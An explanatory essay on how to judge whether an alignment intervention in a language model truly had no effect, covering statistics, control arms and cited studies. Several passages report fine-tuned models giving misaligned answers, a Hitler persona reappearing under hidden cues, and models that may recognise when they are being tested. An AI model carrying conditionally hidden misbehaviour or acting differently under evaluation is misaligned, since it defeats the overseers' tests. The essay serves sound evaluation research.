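# When an alignment intervention leaves the average score unchanged: judging whether it had no effect

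## What an unchanged average can and cannot mean

An alignment intervention is a deliberate change to a language model, usually in its training, meant to make the model behave as its developers or users intend. To evaluate whether it worked, developers give a fixed set of prompts to a version of the model with the intervention and a version without it, score every answer by the same rule, and compare the average scores. If the averages are the same, or so close that chance could explain the difference, the evaluation has produced a null result. A null result can mean that the intervention had no effect, but the test may also have been too small to detect a real change, or the intervention may have raised some scores and lowered others by amounts that cancelled out in the average.

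In an invented example, a company gives its chat model extra safety training and tests it on 100 prompts, 50 of them dangerous requests it should refuse and 50 harmless questions it should answer. The model handles 60 prompts correctly both with and without the training. An engineer who reads the answers one by one finds that the trained model now refuses ten dangerous requests it used to help with, but also ten harmless medical questions it used to answer. The other 80 results are the same. Although the score is unchanged, the training altered one result in five and made the assistant worse for people with medical questions.

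### The outcome with and without the intervention

The usual notation for such cases comes from the statistics of experiments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from units, the things on which a treatment may act: people, plots of land or, for the moment, prompts. Each unit *i* has two potential outcomes. Yᵢ(1) is the score that the prompt would get with the intervention, and Yᵢ(0) is the score that it would get without. The effect on that unit is the difference between them:

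τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

In the invented case τᵢ is +1 for ten prompts, −1 for ten others and 0 for the remaining 80. The average effect is the mean of these numbers over all N units:

τ = (1/N) Σ τᵢ = (10 − 10 + 0)/100 = 0

A doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, so nobody observes both outcomes for one person. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Clinical trials can still estimate the average effect, τ, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. If a random half of the patients take the drug, the gap between the two group means estimates τ, even though each individual effect τᵢ stays unknown. But many different sets of individual effects have the same τ. Among a hundred patients, τ is zero if the drug affects none of them, and also if fifty gain and fifty lose by the same amount.

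Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) further trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on general-purpose questions and answers with no safety-related material. The model then complied with more unsafe requests than before. When they repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model itself had written, compliance was much lower, so the unfamiliar answers caused most of the increase and further training itself caused little. A developer who reports that safety training had no effect therefore has to say whether the comparison is with the model before that training or with a model trained for equally long on neutral text, because the intervention can have an effect relative to one and not the other.

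A causal graph also shows the route an effect takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another represents a direct causal influence, and a chain of arrows pointing the same way is a directed path. In the invented case, one path might run from the safety training to a greater sensitivity to alarming words, then to a refusal, and then to the score.

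Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Another draw would give a somewhat different average for the same model, and a model that picks its words partly at random adds more variation. This variation is called sampling noise, and the standard error measures its typical size. The observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the evaluation were repeated 100 times, each with a new draw of questions, about 95 of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

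For two models that answer the same n questions, Miller calculates the standard error by dividing the variance of the question-by-question differences by n and taking the square root. Ten gains, ten losses and eighty zeros have a variance of about 0.20. The standard error is then √(0.20/100), or about 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +9 points. The measured difference on these 100 prompts is exactly zero, but a gain or loss of eight points across the larger population of prompts would also fit the data.

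### Four claims

Someone who reports that an intervention "had no effect" may mean any of four things:

- The evaluation detected no difference. The confidence interval for the average effect includes zero.
- The average effect is zero: τ = 0 over a stated set of units.
- The intervention changed the outcome of no unit: τᵢ = 0 for every *i*.
- No causal path from the training to the outcome is active.

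The claim about detection describes a dataset, while the other three describe what the intervention does, whether or not anyone has measured it. Those three claims have a strict logical order.

A path is active if opening it to the training's influence would change the outcome for at least one unit, under at least one combination of the other paths being open or blocked. If no path is active, the training changes no unit's outcome. Starting with every path blocked and opening them one at a time leaves each unit's outcome the same at every step, so it is still the same once all the paths are open, as they are when the intervention is in place. This applies only to paths that lead to the measured outcome. Training nearly always changes a model's internal numbers, but those changes may not affect the score.

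An intervention can affect a score through two paths that cancel out, leaving the score unchanged. Suppose that safety training makes a model better at spotting dangerous requests, which by itself would raise its refusal rate by 20 points on every prompt. Suppose the same training also increases the model's tendency to complete whatever task it is given, which by itself would lower the rate by 20 points on every prompt. The refusal rate then stays the same on every prompt, even though the training affects it in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a biological example, in which a gene codes for a protein and also suppresses a second gene that codes for the same protein, so the protein is present whether or not the first gene is. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data commonly rule out such exact cancellation by making an assumption called faithfulness.

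If no unit's outcome changes, the average effect is zero. The converse fails here too, as the invented case shows. Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, give a smaller counterexample with four plots of land. Under one treatment the plots would yield 10, 10, 20 and 30, and under the other 15, 2, 3 and 50. Both sets add up to 70, so the average effect is zero, even though the two treatments give different yields on every plot.

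Two founders of modern statistics, Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, disagreed over these two claims. Fisher tested the hypothesis that a treatment changes no unit at all, now called the sharp null, while Neyman tested the hypothesis that the average effect is zero. When Neyman presented a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society in 1935, Fisher attacked it from the floor, and they never reconciled. Much of the dispute was about algebra and the merits of particular field layouts (Sabbaghi and Rubin find that Neyman had made a mistake), but part of it was about which question is worth answering. It did not matter to Neyman whether two varieties of a crop react a little differently to the soil in different parts of a field, so long as one knows which yields more on a large field. Lang (2015), in *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative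 Experiment*, reports that Neyman apparently saw less practical use in detecting effects on single units when they average out to zero. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne took the other side in 1952, in a passage that Sabbaghi and Rubin reprint. He thought Neyman's hypothesis suited technological experiments on a particular batch of material, but argued that in fundamental research one should want to discover that treatments act differently on different plots, and to explain why.

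A team choosing between two finished language models for one known stream of traffic can reasonably side with Neyman. A team that wants to know whether its training had any effect, and whether to change the data or drop the method, needs to ask Fisher's question. Fisher's question also matters more for users than for fields. A farmer sells the whole harvest, so a good plot makes up for a bad one, but extra safety on ten dangerous requests does not compensate the person whose medical question the model refused.

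### Why failing to detect a difference proves little

Whether an evaluation detects a difference depends on the test as much as on the model. Miller illustrates this by comparing two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", on HumanEval, a real set of 164 programming problems. Galleon scores 3.1 points lower, with a confidence interval from −7.2 to +1.0. The interval includes zero, so the comparison detects no difference, but the result is also consistent with a true loss of seven points.

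In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how large a gap between two models' HumanEval scores must be to reach significance at the conventional 5% level. For models that solve about half of the problems, the gap must be 11 points if an analyst compares only their overall scores, but 2 to 4 points are enough if the analyst compares them problem by problem and averages over many answers to each. A true difference of five points would therefore usually be a null result in the first analysis and a significant one in the second. A significant result can also be wrong, because a test at the 5% level will show a difference about one time in twenty when the true average effect is exactly zero.

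The hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero is a little artificial. Ding (2014) notes in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* that commentators on the 1935 dispute made this complaint about both Fisher's hypothesis and Neyman's. Developers mostly want to know whether the effect is too small to matter. They can test this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin declared in advance. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such tests, along with a comparison of two samples from the same model, where the true effect is known to be zero.

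Ding shows that Neyman's test can reject a zero average effect when Fisher's test, on the same data, fails to reject the sharp null, even though a nonzero average effect implies that the sharp null is false. Ding simulated 1,000 random assignments of 100 units, with 70 treated and 30 not, and applied both tests to each. In 62 cases, Neyman's test rejected and Fisher's did not. Fisher's test rejected only 8 times in all, although the sharp null was false throughout. The two tests estimate the noise differently, and Fisher's estimate is often larger.

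When outcomes are pass-or-fail, a test of the sharp null can also miss effects that cancel out. Ding proves that in the standard randomised designs, every possible test statistic is then equivalent to the difference between the two means. If gains and losses balance, that difference is zero and the test will find no evidence against the sharp null. A trial of a drug that cured ten patients and harmed ten others could therefore show no sign of an effect.

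### Units and weights

An average effect depends on which units are included and how they are weighted. It is a weighted sum, τ = Σ wᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ is the effect on unit i and the weights wᵢ add up to one. An ordinary evaluation score weights every prompt equally, which is only one possible choice of weights.

In the invented case, the training fixed the responses to ten of the 50 dangerous requests and spoiled the responses to ten of the 50 harmless questions, a fifth of each group. If dangerous requests carry a share *d* of the total weight, the average effect is 0.2*d* − 0.2(1 − *d*), or 0.4*d* − 0.2, which is zero only when *d* is one half.

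| How the prompts count | Weight on dangerous requests | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt equally | 50% | 0 |
| By real traffic, if one request in ten is dangerous | 10% | −16 points |
| By harm, if a dangerous request matters three times as much | 75% | +10 points |
| Dangerous requests only | 100% | +20 points |

All four rows describe the same two models and the same 100 pairs of answers. The last row is close to common practice. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions with ten in each of 44 risk categories. Each category counts equally toward the score, regardless of how often real users make such requests. Because all 440 instructions are unsafe, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. On such a test, the company in the invented case would have announced a success.

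Philosophers of causation have argued over the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses John Dupré's example of a rare gene that lowers the risk of lung cancer in people who smoke. Ellery Eells would call smoking a mixed cause of cancer in the whole population, since it raises the risk for most people but lowers it for carriers of the gene. Dupré would still call it a cause, because it raises the risk in a fair sample, where each kind of person counts in proportion to their numbers. The encyclopedia treats this as a dispute about how best to use the word "cause", not about the facts. For evaluations, this means that "safety training improves behaviour" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the population, whereas "safety training changes behaviour" needs no such specification. The average change is zero under every choice of weights if and only if no prompt's outcome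 changed, because one could always put all the weight on a single prompt.

### What repeated prompting can settle

Holland describes circumstances in which the Fundamental Problem is less of an obstacle. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels sure they have seen both outcomes for the same room. This assumes that the response does not depend on when they try and that the first trial does not affect the second. Neither assumption is plausible for a schoolchild who spends a year on a new arithmetic course, but both are close to true for a language model with fixed weights, provided that each prompt opens a fresh conversation. An engineer can put the same question to the versions with and without the intervention as often as the budget allows. Wang notes that a medical treatment cannot be undone for another independent try, and that people cannot completely forget what they thought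 the first time.

The effect on a single prompt can therefore be measured, whereas a drug trial can hardly ever reveal the effect on a single patient. The ten gains and ten losses in the invented case were visible as soon as someone compared the answers, partly because the case assumed that each version always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Most models sometimes answer the same prompt differently. Suppose instead that both versions have a 50% chance of passing each of 40 of the prompts, and that the training did not change this. If each version answered each of those 40 prompts once, their results would differ on about 20 of them, with ten gains and ten losses on average, which is what the engineer found.

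Sampling several answers to each prompt separates the two situations. The outcome of a prompt is then its pass rate, and the sharp null becomes the claim that no pass rate has changed. With K answers from each version and a pass rate near one half, the standard error of the difference on one prompt is √(0.5/K). This is 71 percentage points for a single answer, too large to be useful. For 100 answers it is 7 points, small enough to detect a prompt that went from nearly always passing to nearly always failing. Averaging over more answers reduces the variation between repeated answers, which Wang calls prediction noise, but not data noise, the variation due to which questions are in the test.

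### The training run as the unit

So far the prompts have served as units, but the company applied its intervention to a single training run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example from network engineering, in which a million data packets from one simulation run are one experimental unit observed a million times. Counting them as a million independent replications is pseudoreplication. Likewise, a hundred thousand answers from one trained model are repeated observations of one unit. They can be used to measure very precisely how that model differs from another, but not to predict how the next model from the same recipe would turn out.

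König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect of a change to a training recipe as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the recipe, a is the change, y is the measured outcome, ∅ stands for leaving the recipe alone, and E averages over the random variation from run to run. One run with the change and one without supply a single draw for each of the two averages.

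The same training procedure can give quite different results from one run to the next. Fraser and colleagues ran each of their training procedures five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found a much wider spread in a behaviour that the training did not directly reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic puzzles using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and measured how often the model admitted failure when it had failed. It did so 67.7% of the time before this training and 62.8% afterwards, averaged over 20 runs. The individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, with ten above the starting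 model and ten below. Success on the puzzles varied far less, from 34.0% to 49.0%. As in the invented case, but across runs rather than prompts, large changes in both directions produced a small average effect. A laboratory that had trained the model only once could have reported a large fall or a large rise in how often it admitted failure, depending on the run.

Training runs can produce different results even with the same seed. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the computation was split into batches, which affects only the rounding of numbers. Across six such configurations, the rate of admitted failure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. If a developer trains the versions with and without the intervention in separate runs, a difference on a particular prompt may therefore have nothing to do with the intervention, even if repeated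 prompting has firmly established that difference.

The remedy is to do more runs, but the number needed can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and ran one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores of the three runs differed by more than any change to the data or the recipe had produced. The paper calculates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

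## Checking whether the test could have shown an effect

Repeating the training helps only if the evaluation could have shown the effect. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline for drug companies, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding that one drug is better than another proves that the trial could tell them apart, but a trial that finds no difference usually contains no such proof. According to the FDA, drugs that undoubtedly work for conditions such as depression, anxiety and angina do not consistently beat a placebo, even in well-run trials.

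An unchanged alignment score therefore needs separate evidence that the test could have detected an effect. Most of that evidence comes from the design: what the developers compared, whether the model learned what the training was meant to teach, whether the scores could have risen or fallen, and whether the prompts covered the situations in which behaviour would change.

### The control arm

The control arm is the version of the model that does not receive the intervention. The FDA distinguishes five kinds of control in drug trials, and each has a rough counterpart in training.

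| Control in a drug trial | Counterpart for a language model | What a difference from it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | The model before the intervention | The new data and any side effects of further training |
| Placebo | The same model after equal training on neutral data | The content of the new data |
| Several doses | The same model after more or less of the new data | The amount of the new data |
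| A drug known to work | The same model after training known to change the score | How the new training compares with the known one |
| Patients from outside the trial | Another released model | Everything in which the two models differ |

Comparing a trained model with the untouched model can hide a real effect, because ordinary further training can make a model less safe, as Fraser and colleagues found. Suppose that further training of any kind raises unsafe compliance by eight points, and that the safety content of a new dataset lowers it by eight. The trained model's unsafe compliance is then the same as the original model's, but eight points lower than that of a model trained for equally long on neutral text.

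Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built placebo-like controls into a benchmark for emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets that cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a second copy on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, using the same settings and random seed. The behaviour of these control copies hardly changed, so neither the prompts nor training itself explains why the other copies misbehaved. If the controls had changed as well, that would have suggested a faulty comparison.

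Domingues and colleagues also argue that the shared seed rules out training randomness as the cause of a difference. This seems too strong, because Feng and colleagues saw large differences between runs that shared both seed and data, and Domingues and colleagues trained each version only once.

*LeakScale* (2026) applies the same design to a different question: how much a model's test score rises when it has seen the test's tasks in training. Comparing the exposed model with its starting point would mix that gain with the other effects of the extra training. The researchers therefore compared models trained with the tasks to models trained without them, and found that exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

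### Comparing released models

Few people outside the large companies can afford to train a large model twice, so many researchers instead compare models already released, some with a certain kind of safety training and some without. These models also differ in other ways, and some of those differences may be confounders, which are variables that influence both which models receive the intervention and how well they score. A confounder can make a real effect disappear from the comparison just as easily as it can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

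Imagine 20 released models, ten with a certain safety training and ten without, each built on one of two base models. The training raises the share of test prompts handled correctly by ten points on either base, from 80% to 90% on the older one and from 60% to 70% on the newer one. Models built on the newer base score lower because it follows instructions more readily, including harmful ones. The companies worry more about the newer base, so they use the training mostly on models built on it.

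| | On the older base | On the newer base | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safety training | 2 models at 90% | 8 models at 70% | 74% |
| Without it | 7 models at 80% | 3 models at 60% | 74% |

Anyone who compared the two averages would report that the training had no effect. The gap between the averages is the true effect plus a bias. The bias equals the difference in how often the two groups use the newer base, multiplied by what the newer base does to the score:

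10 + (0.8 − 0.3) × (−20) = 0

Comparing models only with others on the same base recovers the ten points. This works here because the base model is the only confounder and each model's base is known. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,500 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that controlling for the base model was essential to finding the causal relationships among the models' abilities.

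Other confounders are harder to remove. König and colleagues point to calendar time, because newer models have newer architectures and their developers also increasingly tune the training data to resemble benchmark tasks. An analyst cannot adjust for a data mixture that the developer keeps secret. A direct comparison assumes that the two groups would have scored alike without the intervention, which statisticians call exchangeability. König and colleagues stress that analysts cannot test this assumption with data on released models alone. If the estimate changes a lot when the analyst groups the models by base, developer or release date, a confounder may remain, but a stable estimate does not prove that none does.

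The more reliable remedy is to train models for the purpose. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides a public set of reference models that differ in one factor, such as the pretraining data, and are matched on the rest, including the amount of computation.

### Whether the training took hold

Even a well-matched comparison can't show whether an intervention works if the training failed. This can happen without anyone noticing, because the learning rate was too low, there was too little data, or a bug left the new examples out of the training mixture. Evaluators should therefore check whether the training changed what it directly targeted. If a company trains its model to refuse requests for malware, for example, they should test whether the model now refuses requests like those in the training data. If it does not, a null result on a broad safety test reflects a failed training run, and the idea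 behind the training remains untested.

Some of the datasets that Domingues and colleagues use directly target one of the eight behaviours the benchmark measures. Training on such a dataset should increase the targeted behaviour, so they report that increase separately from their main result, as evidence that the training worked, and do not count it as emergent misalignment.

Checking whether the model learned what its training data taught matters when an intervention appears to eliminate a problem, as well as when it appears to do nothing. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the internal activations of a 14-billion-parameter model when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as cautious. Throughout a harmful fine-tune, Nadaf then removed the directions in which these activations differed. Broadly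 misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, removing the directions that differed also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the data taught. The misalignment may have failed to spread, or the model may have learned nothing that could spread.

A substitute for the intervention that takes less compute can give misleading results even when it changes the model. Privacy researchers, for example, often fine-tune a model on some documents several times instead of pretraining it on each document once. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates how much the real model would leak, because repetition strengthens memorisation and models usually forget what they learned early in pretraining. By the same reasoning, a null result from a short fine-tune on safety documents may not hold for a model pretrained on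 the same documents.

### Whether the evaluation detects a known effect

Besides checking the training by measuring uptake, developers can check the evaluation with a positive control, which is a model or a set of answers that certainly shows the effect. For a test that measures flattery, they can deliberately train one model to flatter and see whether its score changes. In drug trials, the FDA considers it often useful to include both a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the new drug is probably weaker. If neither beats the placebo, the trial probably could not have detected a working drug.

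A positive control should be about as subtle as the effect being tested for, because a test that detects a blatantly malicious model may still miss a modest improvement in an ordinary assistant.

One of Nadaf's experiments amounts to a positive control that failed. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning models on insecure code made them broadly misaligned, and that this effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a security course. Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter model on both datasets and had a judge model score 400 answers from each trained version. The expected difference did not appear and was, if anything, reversed. The versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the security-course examples.

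A finer measure did show a difference between the datasets. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of training would shift the model's preference from an aligned reply towards a misaligned one. The shift was larger for plain insecure code in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, though only by about 7% of the shift that the two datasets had in common. The judged answers may be too coarse to show a real difference, or such a small difference at the first step may never affect the behaviour of a model this size. Either way, equal scores from the judge would be weak evidence that two versions of this model are equally well aligned.

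Planting a known effect avoids this ambiguity. In another experiment, Nadaf tested whether the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises, is unusually flat along the directions linked to recklessness. At an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, an exponent of 2, and a flatter minimum has a higher exponent. Nadaf measured about 2.00 in every case, a null result. The same procedure returned 4.00 on an artificial minimum with an exponent of 4, so it would very likely have found a flat direction if there had been one. A developer can test a judge model in the same way, by mixing in answers that people have already marked as harmful.

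When no positive control is available, the FDA lets researchers argue from past trials, if similar trials have regularly detected effective drugs and the new trial followed the same procedures. For a language model, the equivalent evidence is earlier studies in which the same questions, judge and scoring rule detected the effects of similar interventions on similar models. The argument no longer holds if the developer has since replaced the judge, because measured rates of misalignment depend on the judge and on the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

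### Scores with no room to move

Nadaf's untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400 tries, so safety training could not have lowered that score. This is a floor effect, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. Either effect shows up as a control arm score that is already at or near the limit towards which the intervention pushes.

On a multiple-choice test, the effective floor is the score a model would get by guessing. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way to find tests on which models stay at that floor. The researchers plotted scores on eleven benchmarks against training computation, assuming that more computation gives a better model. On WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test with two options per question, accuracy stayed near chance at every budget (50.8% at one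 of them). On BoolQ, accuracy fell as computation rose. They dropped both benchmarks because neither could be used to tell a better model from a worse one at that scale.

Partial floors and ceilings are more common. A rise from 95% to 97% is only two points, but it is 40% of the five points still available. Domingues and colleagues therefore scale each change by its headroom, the distance the score could still have moved, before comparing behaviours with very different starting rates.

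A threshold can also keep a score from changing when the answers have changed. Many studies of emergent misalignment have a judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and count it as misaligned if the rating is below 30. If training lowers a typical answer's rating from 90 to 40, the count does not change. Nadaf found that the judge used only about ten different ratings, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular rating. Reporting the average rating as well as the misalignment rate would reveal such a shift.

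The choice of denominator can also hide a change. For flattery and some other behaviours, Domingues and colleagues exclude refusals from the calculation, since a refusal contains no answer to assess. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 of 100 answers, and after training it refuses a random half of the questions. It now flatters in about ten of 50 answers, so the rate is still about 20%, although the model has become far less useful. Domingues and colleagues report refusals, coherence and general capability alongside each rate, which would reveal the change.

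A small model may also be unable to show the behaviour at all. König and colleagues note that some abilities appear only above a certain scale, so researchers cannot study them in smaller models. If a laboratory tests an intervention against long-term deception on a model too weak to sustain deception, a null result is almost guaranteed.

### Whether the prompts include the right conditions

Situations that an evaluation's prompts leave out do not count towards its average score. If training changes behaviour only in those situations, the test will not detect the change, no matter how many answers the developers collect.

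Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found large effects that the usual questions missed almost completely. The standard test for emergent misalignment has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Three remedies bring the share of misaligned answers on this test close to zero: diluting the harmful training data with ordinary data, training on ordinary data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable or requested. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three with questions that resembled the harmful data.

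For one experiment they created a recipe dataset in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked each of the eight questions 100 times in its usual form and 100 times in a maritime form. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. In the maritime form, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned on the question about being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% on the one about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% on the one about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The model also did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, so a second common evaluation would have given another null result. The difference between the two forms was less clear in GPT-4.1,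 which gave some misaligned answers to the usual questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds for each of the mixtures with 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code, and three for each of the other mixtures. They asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to answer by filling in a template as a Python string. Only this format resembled the code used in training, as the questions were still about boredom and dinner parties.

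| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who compared the 20% version of GPT-4o with the untouched model on the standard questions would have found a difference of less than half a point. Adding a few prompts with the coding instruction would not have helped much if the developer looked only at the average. If one prompt in 50 carried the instruction, the average would have moved by 0.02 × 22.3, or about 0.4 points. To cover an effect like this, a test needs enough prompts of the relevant kind to report their results separately.

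With the coding instruction, the average over the eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but some individual questions did not follow this trend. On some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell, and on others it appeared abruptly past a threshold. A developer who used only one of these questions, which offers to grant the model a single wish, could have concluded that adding insecure code made the model safer over part of the range. Dubiński and colleagues do not think noise explains this, because the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough do not overlap. That is fair evidence, though somewhat weaker if they picked out the peaks and troughs after seeing the results.

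The same work overturned a null result from the original research on emergent misalignment, which had found that models trained on insecure code meant for teaching stayed aligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset with seven seeds and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, with only 0.3% of answers misaligned under the same note.

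Some cues that bring a behaviour back would be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting with training data that leads GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler whenever a question has a certain format. Models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. The researchers trained ten more models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The persona almost disappeared in nine of them, and the tenth was left out of the analysis. When the researchers repeated the instruction at test time, the persona returned in nearly every answer. It also returned, less often, when they told the model never to adopt an unexpected character.

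Dubiński and colleagues found that all three remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and usually lower it when a cue is present. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction. With the training instruction repeated at test time, inoculation left less misalignment when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers (11.6%) than when it had trained on another model's (21.6%). The Hitler persona is an exception, since the repeated instruction brought it out more strongly in inoculated models than in models without inoculation.

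The experiments were small, and Dubiński and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning on this scale a toy setting. They did not test reinforcement learning, which companies use heavily. They knew what the harmful data looked like and could match their cues to it, so the rates show what a well-chosen prompt can bring out, not how often users would meet the behaviour. Still, the pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 and in other researchers' work. In *ContextLift* (2026), mixing in ordinary data cut misaligned answers from more than a third to between 1.9% and 5.6%. A single sentence mentioning the subject of the harmful data raised the rate again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

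Less obvious features of the prompts matter too. Researchers disagree about whether mixing in ordinary data works, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. Longer prompts gave substantially different rates of misalignment. A prompt that looks like a test can also act as a cue if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that someone is probably testing it.

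Even with a carefully matched control arm, a comparison can mislead if the test prompts resemble one arm's training prompts more than the other's. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) point out in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that some interventions create this difference. If a model is trained with an inoculation instruction and tested without it, the test is less like its training than it is for a control that never had the instruction. Both models may have learned the same bad behaviour, but the test may bring it out only in the control. Developers can check for this by testing both arms with and without the instruction.

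Domingues and colleagues exclude test items on the same subject as the training data, so that they measure misbehaviour that has spread beyond that subject. This is sensible, but it creates a similar difficulty because it removes some of the prompts most likely to contain a cue. A model with conditional misalignment could therefore look better on their benchmark than it is. A developer who wants to know whether training had any effect should put these items back and report them separately.

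Nobody can test every possible cue, so the best place to begin is with the subjects, formats and standing instructions in the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to rank the candidates. Prompts tended to bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when the internal activations they produced were closer to those produced by the inoculation instruction. This similarity predicted a prompt's strength better than comparisons of the text alone. The method requires access to the model's activations and knowledge of the training instruction, which the developer has but an outside evaluator usually does not.

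## Checking whether the data can rule out an effect that matters

An evaluation with the right control arm and prompts can still be too small. In a second invented example, a company tests its model with and without safety training on 500 prompts, asking each prompt once. The results differ on 60 prompts. The training turned 30 failures into passes and 30 passes into failures, so the two scores are equal.

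The difference here is not statistically significant, but that is not evidence of equal performance. As with Miller's fictional models, the result is also consistent with a real loss, in this case two points. To claim that the effect is too small to matter, the company has to show that the data would be surprising if the effect were large enough to matter.

### What McNemar's test detects

The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to check whether a more efficient way of running a model has damaged it. The test ignores the prompts that both versions pass or both fail. It counts the losses *b*, which only the original version passes, and the gains *c*, which only the changed version passes. If the average effect is zero, each of these *b* + *c* prompts is equally likely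 to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Thirty losses and 30 gains are what a fair coin would give on average. With 40 losses and 20 gains, the result would be significant, since fewer than two in a hundred sets of 60 tosses are that lopsided.

The noise in the comparison also depends only on the prompts that changed. When the true average effect is zero, the standard error of the difference is √(*p_d*/*n*), where *p_d* = (*b* + *c*)/*n* is the rate at which the two versions disagree. In the example, it is √(0.12/500), or 1.55 percentage points.

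Comparing only the two overall scores would give a larger standard error, as in Wang's HumanEval example. Kübler and colleagues calculate that it would be about 2.2 times too large for models that pass half the items and disagree on a tenth of them. When they compressed part of the working memory of Llama-3.1 8B, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. This loss would have been hard to detect from the overall scores, but their item-by-item test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

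### Declaring a margin

McNemar's test cannot establish that two models are equally good, however sensitive it is. An equivalence test can support the weaker claim that any difference in their average scores is too small to matter. The company first declares a margin *m*, the largest change in the average that it would ignore. The test then assumes that the true effect is at least *m* in either direction, and the company may claim equivalence only if the data contradict that assumption.

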